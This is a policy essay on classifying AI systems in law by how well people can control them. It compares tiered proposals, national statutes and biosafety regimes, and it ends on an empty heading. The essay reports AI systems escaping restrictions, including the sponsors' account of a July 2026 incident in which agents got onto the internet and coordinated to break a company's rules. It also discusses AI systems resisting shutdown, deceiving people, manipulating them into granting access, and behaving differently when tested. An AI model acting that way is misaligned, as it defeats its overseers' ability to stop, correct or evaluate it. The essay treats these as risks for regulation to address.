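# Designing a Legal Classification of AI Systems by Controllability

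## What it means to sort AI systems by how well they can be controlled

A legal classification sorts things that differ by degree into a few named classes and attaches duties to each class. The controllability of an AI system is how reliably authorised people can direct, correct, limit and stop it in the conditions in which they use it. A classification by controllability would sort systems on that basis and attach stricter duties where control is weaker. *Classifying AI Systems*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the general procedure, which is to choose observable characteristics and give every system a predefined label for each one. A label gains legal force when a legislature ties consequences to it, such as a licence requirement or a duty to have a person monitor the system.

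Road law, for example, sorts goods vehicles into classes by mass, although mass varies continuously. In most of Europe, an ordinary car licence covers vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes, and anyone who drives a heavier one generally needs a lorry licence. This means nobody has to decide separately for each vehicle how much training its driver should have. The drawback is that vans rated at 3,490 and 3,510 kilograms fall under different rules even though they are practically the same. Manufacturers, knowing the limit, also sell many vans rated at exactly 3,500 kilograms.

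*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that grew out of an expert meeting at Oxford, argues for fixed classes in AI on similar grounds. Tiers force the people who manage a risk to decide in advance which levels they will not accept and to commit to a response. As an example, the memo describes a hypothetical society that accepts an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm but not 95%, and a 1% chance of serious harm but not 5%. Science cannot set these cut-offs because they depend on how much risk a society will tolerate. When the memo was written, AI companies were mostly choosing the levels themselves.

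### The five working parts

Any classification of this kind has five parts, which the van illustrates. The criterion is the property that decides the class, here the van's maximum permitted mass. The test is the procedure for finding a thing's class, which for a van is an engineering assessment of parts such as its axles and brakes. The assigner is whoever fixes the class. This may be a public body with the legal power to do so (the competent authority) or the maker, as with most high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act. The duties are the requirements that follow from the class, such as the driver's licence. The fifth part is the correction of errors, as when police stop a van, weigh it and find that it is too heavy for its class.

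AI systems are harder to test than vans, and errors are harder to correct. A developer can change an AI system's behaviour overnight with an update, whereas a van's axles stay as they were on the day of approval. Caputo and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the classification at set points, from before the main training run until after release.

### Use, capability, compute and company

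Legislators have so far preferred to classify AI systems by properties other than controllability. The AI Act, the first legal framework on AI according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, sorts systems mostly by intended use. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a tool that summarises novels is not, even if both use the same model. This approach attaches duties to the uses where people can get hurt, but its weakness is that it relies on the seller to state, when the product goes on sale, how it will be used. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that a family buys for cleaning and that becomes an elderly person's main companion, without any change to its technical specifications.

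A law can instead sort systems by capability, meaning what a system can do, regardless of what its buyer wants it for. One test that Caputo and colleagues describe measures how much a model improves a person's ability to synthesise dangerous biological agents, compared with a baseline such as internet search. A legislature could put every model that exceeds a set level of improvement into its top class. But a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails today may succeed next month if somebody finds a better way to prompt it.

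Lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, as a proxy for the property that matters, which is much harder to measure. California's frontier AI law, as signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That proxy is already becoming less reliable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models the AI developer Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, so a threshold of 10^26 would exclude them. Kaplan mainly discusses a different proxy, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This proxy is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach the model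 to write code and solve problems.

The law can also sort companies instead of systems. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three US states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, the fuller duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold spares small firms the paperwork, and revenue is hard to hide, but a developer's revenue is no guide to whether anyone can stop a given system.

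### Why capability and controllability come apart

Controllability is a property of a deployed system, which includes the model's tools, permissions, memory, monitoring and setting, whereas compute is a property of the model itself, the trained software. A user can end the work of a model in a chat window by closing the window. Closing the window doesn't stop the same model if it has a company's passwords and a schedule that restarts it every morning.

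Take two invented systems. A research institute runs one of the strongest models in existence as a proof checker. The model sits on a computer with no network connection, reads a mathematical proof, prints a verdict and shuts down, and a technician can cut the power at any moment. A small wholesaler, meanwhile, has a purchasing bot built on a cheap and dated model. The bot can read all of the firm's mail, place orders and pay invoices. It runs on several rented servers of which nobody has a list, and the contractor who set it up has left. The duties that each would attract depend heavily on what the law sorts by:

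| Basis of the classification | Proof checker | Purchasing bot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Light | Light |
| Capability | Strict | Light |
| Training compute | Strict | Light |
| Company | Strict, if a large developer built the model and bears the duties | Light |
| Controllability | Light | Strict |

Only a classification by controllability would bring the wholesaler's bot to an official's attention. But controllability depends partly on capability, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way out of its sealed computer or persuade the technician to connect it to something. The classification must therefore count capability as evidence about controllability, but not as a substitute for the other evidence.

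A more serious difficulty is that weak control does not by itself make a system dangerous. Suppose a hobbyist wrote a program that posts a joke about the weather every day, and has since lost the password. Nobody can correct the program or easily stop it, but nobody needs to. Safety regulators distinguish hazard, the capacity to do harm, from risk, which also counts how likely the harm is, given exposure and safeguards. Petrol is the same hazard in a sealed tank as in an open bucket beside a stove, but the risk is much greater beside the stove. Caputo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI when they argue that the threat from a capability also depends on who is using it and in what setting.

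Controllability is one of the safeguards, so it affects risk but reveals little about hazard. A law that sorted systems by controllability alone would treat the joke program as strictly as a trading system that its owners can no longer control. The scheme therefore also needs a minimum level of hazard, either as a condition for inclusion or as a second criterion alongside controllability. I don't think this is a reason to give up on classifying systems by controllability.

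### The nearest things in law

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction has enacted a scheme that sorts AI systems mainly by controllability. Several have instead made control a duty or a principle. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to build them so that a person can interrupt them, but it classifies systems as high-risk by their use. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed tiers that determine which controllability requirements a system must meet. According to China's State Council, the guidelines on AI agents that three government bodies issued in May 2026 include safety and controllability among their principles. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines grade agents by application scenario and potential impact. They also distinguish decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's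 authorisation and those the agent may take alone, but this doesn't classify the agents themselves, since one agent could easily face all three kinds.

Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has come closest to classifying AI systems by controllability. It defines three classes of autonomy. In a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions that a person can still correct or cancel, and in a high-autonomy system such correction is "completely excluded or technically impossible". The boundary between medium and high autonomy is in effect a controllability criterion, but a crude one, because the medium class includes both systems whose operators can cancel a decision within a second and systems whose operators might take three days.

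The statute lacks most of the other parts that a working classification needs. It contains no test for the autonomy classes and makes nobody responsible for assigning them. Owners classify their systems only by risk, on a separate scale, and the duty to keep documentation depends on the system's impact. For highly autonomous systems, the statute only refers to other laws. The fines listed in a summary by the accounting firm EY (2025) apply to high-risk systems and to labelling. An earlier draft would have banned fully autonomous systems outside their owner's control, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*, but the enacted text has no such ban. It does require owners and users to ensure continuous control over their systems, which is odd given that one of its classes is for systems that nobody can correct.

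The Kazakh risk scale is also relevant, perhaps by accident. It ranks systems by the damage that would follow from their disruption or termination, with a national emergency at the top. People could therefore switch off a high-risk system only by causing great damage. Loss of control means that people cannot stop or correct a system, or can do so only by causing such damage, so the scale captures part of it.

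EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, describes a comparable scale for aviation. Its four levels run from automated gathering of information (level 0) to operations with limited or no real-time human intervention (level 3). The levels come from a 2023 roadmap, not enacted law, and they measure autonomy, or how much a system does without people. Autonomy is different from controllability. A driverless metro train is highly autonomous, yet its control room can halt it in seconds. EASA recognises this difference. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask how the override works and whether the human's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong.

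### Wrong classes, and three older regimes

An AI system is under-classified when its class carries weaker duties than its properties call for, and over-classified when the duties are stricter than that. Kazakhstan already has a likely case of under-classification. A commentary on the legal site Chambers warns that online shops may label their recommendation feeds "low autonomy" on the theory that the customer makes the final choice by clicking. The commentary calls this a legal error because the human in the definition is someone on the operator's side, and no employee can approve a feed that software assembles in milliseconds. It also treats the statute's bans on manipulation as aimed mainly at highly autonomous systems. That reading would make the "low autonomy" label valuable to shops, but the text of the bans covers AI systems of every class.

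The harm from over-classification is less dramatic. A hospital might wait months for permission to use a scheduling tool whose override works well, while inspectors spend time on it that they needed for other work. But this error tends to come to light, because the hospital or its supplier will complain. Under-classification is less likely to be noticed, because the firm has no reason to report it and the people whom the system might harm seldom know that it has been classified.

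Regulators in biosafety, chemicals and explosives have dealt with both errors for decades. Each field sorts hazardous things into classes with duties attached, and each has a record of mistakes and evasion. They differ on questions that a controllability scheme would have to settle. Biosafety specialists assess the microbe separately from the laboratory that contains it. Chemical suppliers classify many of their own products. Explosives authorities test an article as packaged, so the same charge can be classified differently depending on its packaging. These older regimes are least helpful on testing, because an AI model might recognise a test and behave differently as a result, which microbes and explosives do not do.

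## Existing proposals and how each draws its tiers

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 come close to sorting AI systems by controllability, but each uses criteria that are easier to write down instead of measuring controllability directly. These criteria differ so much that one proposal would require a mathematical proof before anyone could deploy an ordinary coding agent, while another could make possessing the same agent a crime.

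### Counting strong properties

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets a system's tier by counting how many of three properties are strong: autonomy, generality and intelligence. It adds a further tier for very large amounts of compute. Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the world, without significant human oversight. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. The institute likens the scheme to the five-tier US classification of drugs and to the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic applies to its own models.

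| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | No strong property | None | None |
| RT1 | One strong property | None | Safety audits by the authorities of every country where people can use the system, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| RT2 | Two strong properties | Registration with the developer's national authority | Approval of a company assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
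| RT3 | Three strong properties | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability, cybersecurity, a kill switch that nobody can remove and robustness to malicious use |
| RT4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or more than 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

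The institute itself places AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in RT1 because it beats any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. It places OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in RT2 because o3 is strong in generality and intelligence.

A typical coding agent of 2026 scores higher and falls in RT3. On autonomy, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Code as an agent that autonomously performs engineering tasks usually done by skilled engineers. Such agents run on language models at least as broad as GPT-4, which the institute already counts as strongly general, and o3 had met the standard for intelligence by early 2025. The agents count as general even though a developer might object that they only write code, because code can be used for almost anything a computer can do, and the same agent will analyse a survey or draft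 a contract if asked.

The table below adds the two invented systems from the previous section, the isolated proof checker and the wholesaler's purchasing bot.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT1 |
| o3 | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT2 |
| Proof checker | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT2 |
| Purchasing bot | Strong | Strong | Weak | RT2 |
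| Coding agent of 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT3 |

The proof checker and the purchasing bot are in the same tier, although only the proof checker is easy to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, systems in higher tiers are harder to control, so the count serves as a proxy for controllability. It works poorly for this pair because it is mostly based on what a system can do and leaves out who holds the passwords. Autonomy is a partial exception because it also depends on how people deploy the model.

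The lower tiers also include some harmless programs. A chess program on a phone plays better than any grandmaster, so it counts as strong in intelligence and would need a safety audit in every country where people can download it. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That puts it in RT2 with o3, so its developer would have to submit a quantified bound on the risk that it causes major harm. Requiring a minimum level of hazard would exclude both programs.

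### Whether the third tier amounts to a ban

RT3 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a written specification in every case the specification covers. Testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Engineers have formally verified small, carefully structured programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. A coding agent's behaviour, by contrast, comes from billions of numerical weights that no engineer wrote.

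Specifying the property is at least as hard as proving it. The institute wants a proof that the system will never resist being turned off, so someone would first have to define resistance. If an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's database when it is told to stop, and it takes another minute to leave the records in a usable state, that might be resistance or good engineering. A person has to decide which before a human or machine can begin the proof.

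The institute hopes that AI systems will soon write new software that does what today's neural networks have learned to do, in a form that allows proof. It doesn't expect developers to verify the networks themselves. In its FAQ, the institute acknowledges that "we have no idea how to control" AGI, its term for a system strong in all three properties. RT3 therefore bans deployment of the coding agent for now, because no developer can yet meet the requirements. Training remains legal if the authority approves the plan.

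An authority could soften this by accepting proofs about the equipment around the agent. The program that revokes the agent's credentials and halts its servers is ordinary code that engineers could plausibly verify. Such a proof might satisfy the requirement for a kill switch, but it would not show robustness to malicious use, because whether the agent helps a thief depends on the neural network itself.

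The developer can also avoid the stricter duties by weakening one of the three properties. Autonomy is the easiest to give up. An agent that waits for a person's approval before every consequential action drops to RT2. I count this in the scheme's favour, since the developer has to give people more control to get the lighter duties. But the definition depends on whether oversight is "significant", and an engineer who approves four hundred requests a day may not be providing significant oversight.

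RT2 also imposes a significant burden. The institute compares RT2's quantified risk limits to the studies of meltdown risk that nuclear regulators review. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of records of pump and valve failures, but the developer of a new model has no similar records. The burden depends largely on how wide a margin of error the authority would tolerate, which the proposal does not specify.

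### Safety cases and liability

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, starts from the same three properties but asks for different evidence. He ties licences in the higher tiers to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development and again before deployment, while weaker or more specialised ones would face proportionate oversight.

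For a coding agent, a safety case could combine the results of shutdown drills, a list of everything the agent's credentials give it access to, and a plan for what to do if monitoring fails. The authority could then approve the agent for a closed test environment but refuse it for a hospital's live network. Approval would not necessarily require a formal proof of the agent's own behaviour. The drawback is that the decision would depend more on an official's judgement. A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, but an official reading a three-hundred-page argument, with forty more to review, can become too tired to scrutinise it properly.

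Aguirre also wants a system's class to affect its developer's liability. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm their systems cause even if nobody proves they were careless. Safe harbours would exempt developers of more limited and controllable systems. Liability could work where inspection doesn't, because insurers would ask about a system's class before any inspector arrived. But judges would have to decide after an accident, from conflicting expert testimony, whether an agent's generality had been "high". Regulators could later clarify a vague definition through guidance, but that wouldn't help a defendant judged by the definition in force at the time.

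Above these tiers, Aguirre would set hard caps on the compute used for training and operation, in the belief that no evidence could justify allowing the top class. Aguirre calls superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable", arguing that people can neither understand nor predict it. A regulator who accepted this would have no reason to consider a safety case from a developer of such a system.

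### Grading outcomes instead of systems

A different approach is to grade what happens when control fails. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, do this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed them on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm), with economic impact as a proxy. They then divided the range into three categories:

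- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. They fall below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark out events of national importance.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult to contain, though people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events of maximum severity that are permanent, such as human extinction.

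The boundaries are deliberately inexact. The playbook aims to bring some order to conflicting definitions of loss of control, and the differences between them would matter in law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat a loss of control as irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that people have no clear path to regaining control. An operator that halts a runaway agent after two weeks could have suffered a loss of control under the first definition but not the second. A bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that replies in French to somebody who asked for English.

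A licensing officer can't apply the three categories directly to a system that has not yet done anything, but could measure its hazard by the worst outcome its deployment might plausibly cause. The hobbyist's joke program from the previous section would never get beyond deviation, whereas a trading system at a large bank might reach bounded loss of control. The threshold would need to be lower to account for ordinary victims, because if the purchasing bot emptied the wholesaler's account and bankrupted the firm, the loss would be far too small to count as a national event. The top category covers human extinction, so it is useful for planning but not for reporting events after they happen.

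The playbook's practical advice is closer to a controllability classification than its categories are. Stix and colleagues consider current knowledge of models' capabilities and inclinations too limited to rely on, so they concentrate on factors outside the model: the deployment context (the use and the environment), the affordances (the system's available means of affecting the world) and the permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with them). For a coding agent, access to a payment service is an affordance, and a rule that it may read invoices but not pay them is a permission. An official could check both without examining the model's internals. Stix and colleagues still take some account of capability, warning that future systems may manipulate people into granting them more access.

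### One forbidden trait

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the US Senate), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the bluntest of the four proposals. It would ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

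The bill also creates a class of "advanced" systems, defined by training compute. Work on these systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan reports that companies would then need a charter to build or sell them. The department's head could change the compute threshold as the technology advances, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

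A further prohibition is more closely related to control. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. As Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), nobody could develop, possess or fund a system that displays even one of them, or deploy it, even inside a company. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists among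 the abilities the bill would ban.

Of the six traits in the bill, subverting shutdown, self-modification and deception bear on whether people can control a system. The other three are capabilities that would be dangerous even in a perfectly obedient system, which might, for example, help a user poison someone. The bill treats all six alike and, at least as the press describes them, sets no minimum degree for most of them. On a plain reading, the deception trait would therefore cover poker programs, which have bluffed professional players since the 2010s.

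Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies already have. The evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which stated that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. People could dispute whether an improvement "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, puts the maximum at 20 years in prison.

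The sponsors say the state of current models makes the bill necessary. Their announcement cites a July 2026 incident in which, by their account, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The sponsors also say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to halt or pause development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would not pause all AI. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Wilkins described it in November as gaining momentum after the Democrats won their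 majority.

Schlangen is right about the reach of the list, though the sponsors might not mind. But whatever one thinks of the danger, the list works poorly as a classification. If every leading model has a forbidden trait, a company that can halt its agents within a second falls in the same class as one that needs two weeks to notice that they have escaped. Neither company would gain anything in law by improving its control unless it also removed the trait. The sponsors' early summary does give the new department the task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might bring a model back within the law. A developer could conceivably remove a model's ability to subvert shutdown commands, but removing its ability to automate research would be much harder because that ability draws on the same programming skill that customers pay for.

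### Objections to sorting by controllability

Some critics would reject controllability as a basis for classification however well a legislature drafted it. Their first objection is that controllability is a property of the deployment rather than the model. A developer may sell one model to ten thousand customers who each connect it to different things. An authority would then have to classify every deployment, or classify one and be wrong about many of the others.

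The law should classify deployed systems. This would take less work than it first appears, because most deployments follow a few patterns, such as a chat assistant with no credentials or a coding agent confined to a test server. The authority could set a class for each pattern and require operators who add permissions to apply again. This approach doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because they have no deployment when they are released, and the developer can't know what people attach to them afterwards. The authority would have to classify these models by the worst setting that is reasonably likely, which would put many useful ones in a strict class.

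Other critics would regulate how AI is used or the companies that develop it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a rival bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is closest to regulating use. Common Dreams reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy AI agents. The case for regulating companies is that there are few enough leading developers for an inspector to visit them all. This approach also covers systems that a company runs only for itself, such as the agents in the July incident, which a law about products on sale could miss.

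Both approaches belong alongside a controllability classification. A hiring tool that its operator can stop at any moment may still discriminate against older applicants, and rules about hiring are the remedy for that. But an inspector who visits a developer needs a specific test to apply, and asking whether the company can find and halt every agent it runs is a test of controllability, even if the result goes onto the company's licence. Company-based rules would also not cover the wholesaler's purchasing bot.

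The most radical objection comes from people who want strict rules. If advanced AI is uncontrollable, as Aguirre argues of superhuman systems, then an official "controllable" label could do harm. Customers would trust it, and operators would receive certificates for systems that had so far obeyed every order. A scale might also suggest that the top class differs from the next one down only in degree, even though the control methods that work for lower classes don't work at all for the top one.

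This argument is about where to draw a line, and a classification can draw it, since a legislature could ban systems in the highest class. Aguirre needs the lower classes too, because the same essay recommends "Tool AI", meaning systems engineered to be controllable at a level that matches their capability, and somebody has to decide which systems qualify. A misleading label is still a danger, and the danger is greatest just below the line, where a system may be capable enough to pass a controllability test without being controllable in use.

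One precaution is to word the class narrowly. A certificate could state that named people stopped a specific agent with specific permissions within a given time on a given date, and it could expire when any of those conditions changed. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if developers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, which is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on superintelligence. They therefore treat preparedness as something people have to maintain for as long as the systems are in use.

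## Biosafety levels: separating the hazard from the containment

Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after biosafety levels, which describe the containment a laboratory provides. Microbiologists grade the hazard of the organisms themselves on a separate scale of risk groups. A risk assessment of the planned work determines which biosafety level it requires. An organism in risk group 3 therefore doesn't always belong in a level 3 laboratory, though people often assume it does because both scales run from 1 to 4.

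| | Risk group (the organism) | Biosafety level (the practices and the building) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not make healthy adults ill | Open benches, hand washing, basic training |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious and often treatable | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that may splash or create a mist |
| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease, though treatment or prevention may exist | Cabinets for all open work, air that flows inwards, two sets of self-closing doors |
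| 4 | Causes serious or lethal disease, usually without a treatment | Suits with their own air supply or gas-tight cabinets, in an isolated zone |

An AI law could likewise grade the harm a model could do separately from the arrangements that keep it under control. If a single grade covered both, an official could not tell whether a system moved up a class because the model became more capable or because its operator stopped monitoring it.

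### One bacterium at several levels

*Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, forms spores that survive harsh conditions. People can catch the disease by inhaling the spores, but they don't pass it on to each other, and antibiotics work if treatment starts early. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) puts the bacterium in Risk Group 2. European Union law puts it in group 3, presumably because lawmakers gave more weight to how deadly the disease is without treatment.

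The risk group is only the starting point for choosing a biosafety level. The standard American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), advises laboratories to identify the hazards of the organism and then those of the procedure before choosing a level. It also advises them to have a biosafety specialist review the choice and to check that staff have the skills for the work.

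Suppose a hospital laboratory receives blood from a farmer who may have anthrax. Technicians grow a small culture to identify the bacterium, and BMBL recommends level 2 for this. A researcher then wants to grow several litres of the same strain and spin it in a centrifuge. If a tube cracks, the centrifuge can throw an aerosol, a mist fine enough to inhale, into the room. BMBL recommends level 3 for large quantities of the bacterium and for procedures likely to produce aerosols. The risk group stays the same because the organism hasn't changed.

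The level can also fall. If the researcher kills the bacteria with radiation or chemicals, which microbiologists call inactivation, other laboratories can handle the remains on an ordinary bench, for example to test an anthrax detector. This saves a great deal of money and trouble, but it is safe only if the bacteria are actually dead.

### Guidance, funding conditions and law

In the United States, the legal force of these precautions depends on who pays for the work and which organism it involves. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publish BMBL as guidance, and neither can fine a laboratory for ignoring it. Revisions are slow, with eleven years between the 2009 edition and the current one. Potts, in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes a revision process that runs "as needed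 with no ongoing review".

Institutions that accept NIH money must follow the NIH Guidelines in research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and may lose their grants if they don't. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a broader replacement. The draft would also cover natural pathogens and toxins, according to a comparison by NIH (2026), and would require institutions to report every incident at levels 3 and 4. The comment period closed in October.

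The Federal Select Agent Program is legally binding. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly, and it covers a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, which had 65 entries in August 2016. Laboratories must register before they possess, use or transfer anything on the list. An organisation can be fined up to $500,000 for each violation, and an individual can go to prison for up to five years. Under the regulations, laboratories should also consider BMBL when they write their biosafety plans, which gives the manual some indirect legal force.

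A dangerous organism can fall outside all the binding rules. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a laboratory had failed to inactivate the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and that only the laboratory had known about the failure. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) explains that this bacterium is not a select agent, and that federal rules require reports only for select agents and recombinant pathogens.

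### Live anthrax with a death certificate

In June 2014, a CDC scientist working at level 3 prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria to test a faster way of identifying them. The internal review by CDC (2014) found that the scientist had borrowed a chemical treatment from colleagues who used it on *Brucella*, which doesn't form spores. The scientist treated the extracts for ten minutes and spread samples on growth plates. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so the scientist moved the extracts to level 2 laboratories, although the colleagues' method called for a 48-hour wait. The plates should have gone into a steriliser, but its door was hard to open, so they went back into the incubator. A week later, another scientist found anthrax growing on one of them.

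As many as 70 employees may have been near live bacteria, and none fell ill. CDC considered exposure highly unlikely, because the extracts that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals rather than ten minutes. But when it later treated 50,000 spores for the full 24 hours, four colonies still grew. The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. The safeguards it introduced afterwards were for DNA preparations, but the 2014 experiment used protein.

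A much larger failure came to light the following year at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that supplied dead anthrax for research on detectors and other defences. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway produced 86 lots between 2004 and 2015, tested each one and issued a "death certificate" for it. In May 2015, a private company found live spores in a shipment. Dugway retested the 33 lots it still had and found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all fifty states and nine foreign countries. Nobody fell ill, but 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

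According to Inside Defense, a Pentagon review in July 2015 concluded that the staff seemed to have followed their protocols correctly and that the protocols were deficient. Five months later, however, the Army's investigators found evidence that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the documents supporting the certificates. The investigators still could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, partly because damaged spores may be able to repair themselves after passing a test.

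The tests could also miss live spores because they covered only part of each lot. Testing uses up the material, and GAO found that the share tested ranged from 1% to 50%. Suppose that ten live spores remain, scattered at random, and that any live spore in the tested part will grow. If technicians test a fraction *f* of the lot, they miss all ten with probability (1 − *f*)^10. That is about 90% if they test 1% of the lot, 35% if they test 10%, and 0.1% if they test half. Legally, a sample counted as dead only if it contained no live spores. The Army's investigators pointed out that a laboratory could prove this only by testing the whole lot, which would leave nothing to use.

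GAO's review covered failures of this kind from 2003 to 2015. The Select Agent Program first told the auditors about 10, and the auditors found 11 more in the programme's own database. The programme's reporting form had no field for failed inactivation. Eight of the 21 failures involved anthrax, and 15 involved chemical treatment alone. At one university, a faulty heating block had left bacteria alive, and nobody tested the samples because staff had done the procedure "thousands of times" without a problem. None of the 21 failures caused an infection. The failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many inactivations laboratories carried out, and some failures probably went unnoticed.

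### How a declaration ended the checks

At both CDC and Dugway, the laboratory that wanted to move the material also declared it dead. Each Dugway certificate also removed the material from the Select Agent Program's rules. A laboratory that holds only dead anthrax doesn't have to register with the program, so recipients that held nothing else on its list were exempt too. Some laboratories kept no record of where they sent inactivated material, and the Pentagon needed months to identify everyone who had received Dugway's.

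Inspectors, who visited every two or three years, could have caught the problem earlier, but they checked written procedures and the state of the building rather than how staff produced the dead anthrax. The Army's investigators added that laboratories tended to cut back their work before announced inspections. Dugway's own tests sometimes found live spores. When they did, according to a senior official there, staff irradiated the lot again and retested it until it passed. Nobody reviewed the method even after several such failures, and a customer finally discovered the live spores.

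The penalties were light and uneven. GAO reported that the programme referred 10 of the 21 failures for further investigation, and that only one led to a fine, of $150,000 for a private laboratory. Before Dugway, the programme had never required a federal laboratory to write a corrective plan after such a failure, although it had required plans from two universities and a company. Since 2017, the regulations have required laboratories to validate their inactivation methods in-house and to send a signed certificate with the material, but each laboratory still signs its own certificate.

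A controllability law would have the same weakness if its lowest class carried no duties. A developer could declare an agent easy to stop, and the authority would have no reason to look at it again. The lowest class therefore needs a few checks. The authority could retest a random sample of its systems, and developers could keep a list of who had received copies, so that the copies could be traced if the declaration was wrong.

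### Coronaviruses and the meaning of "enhanced"

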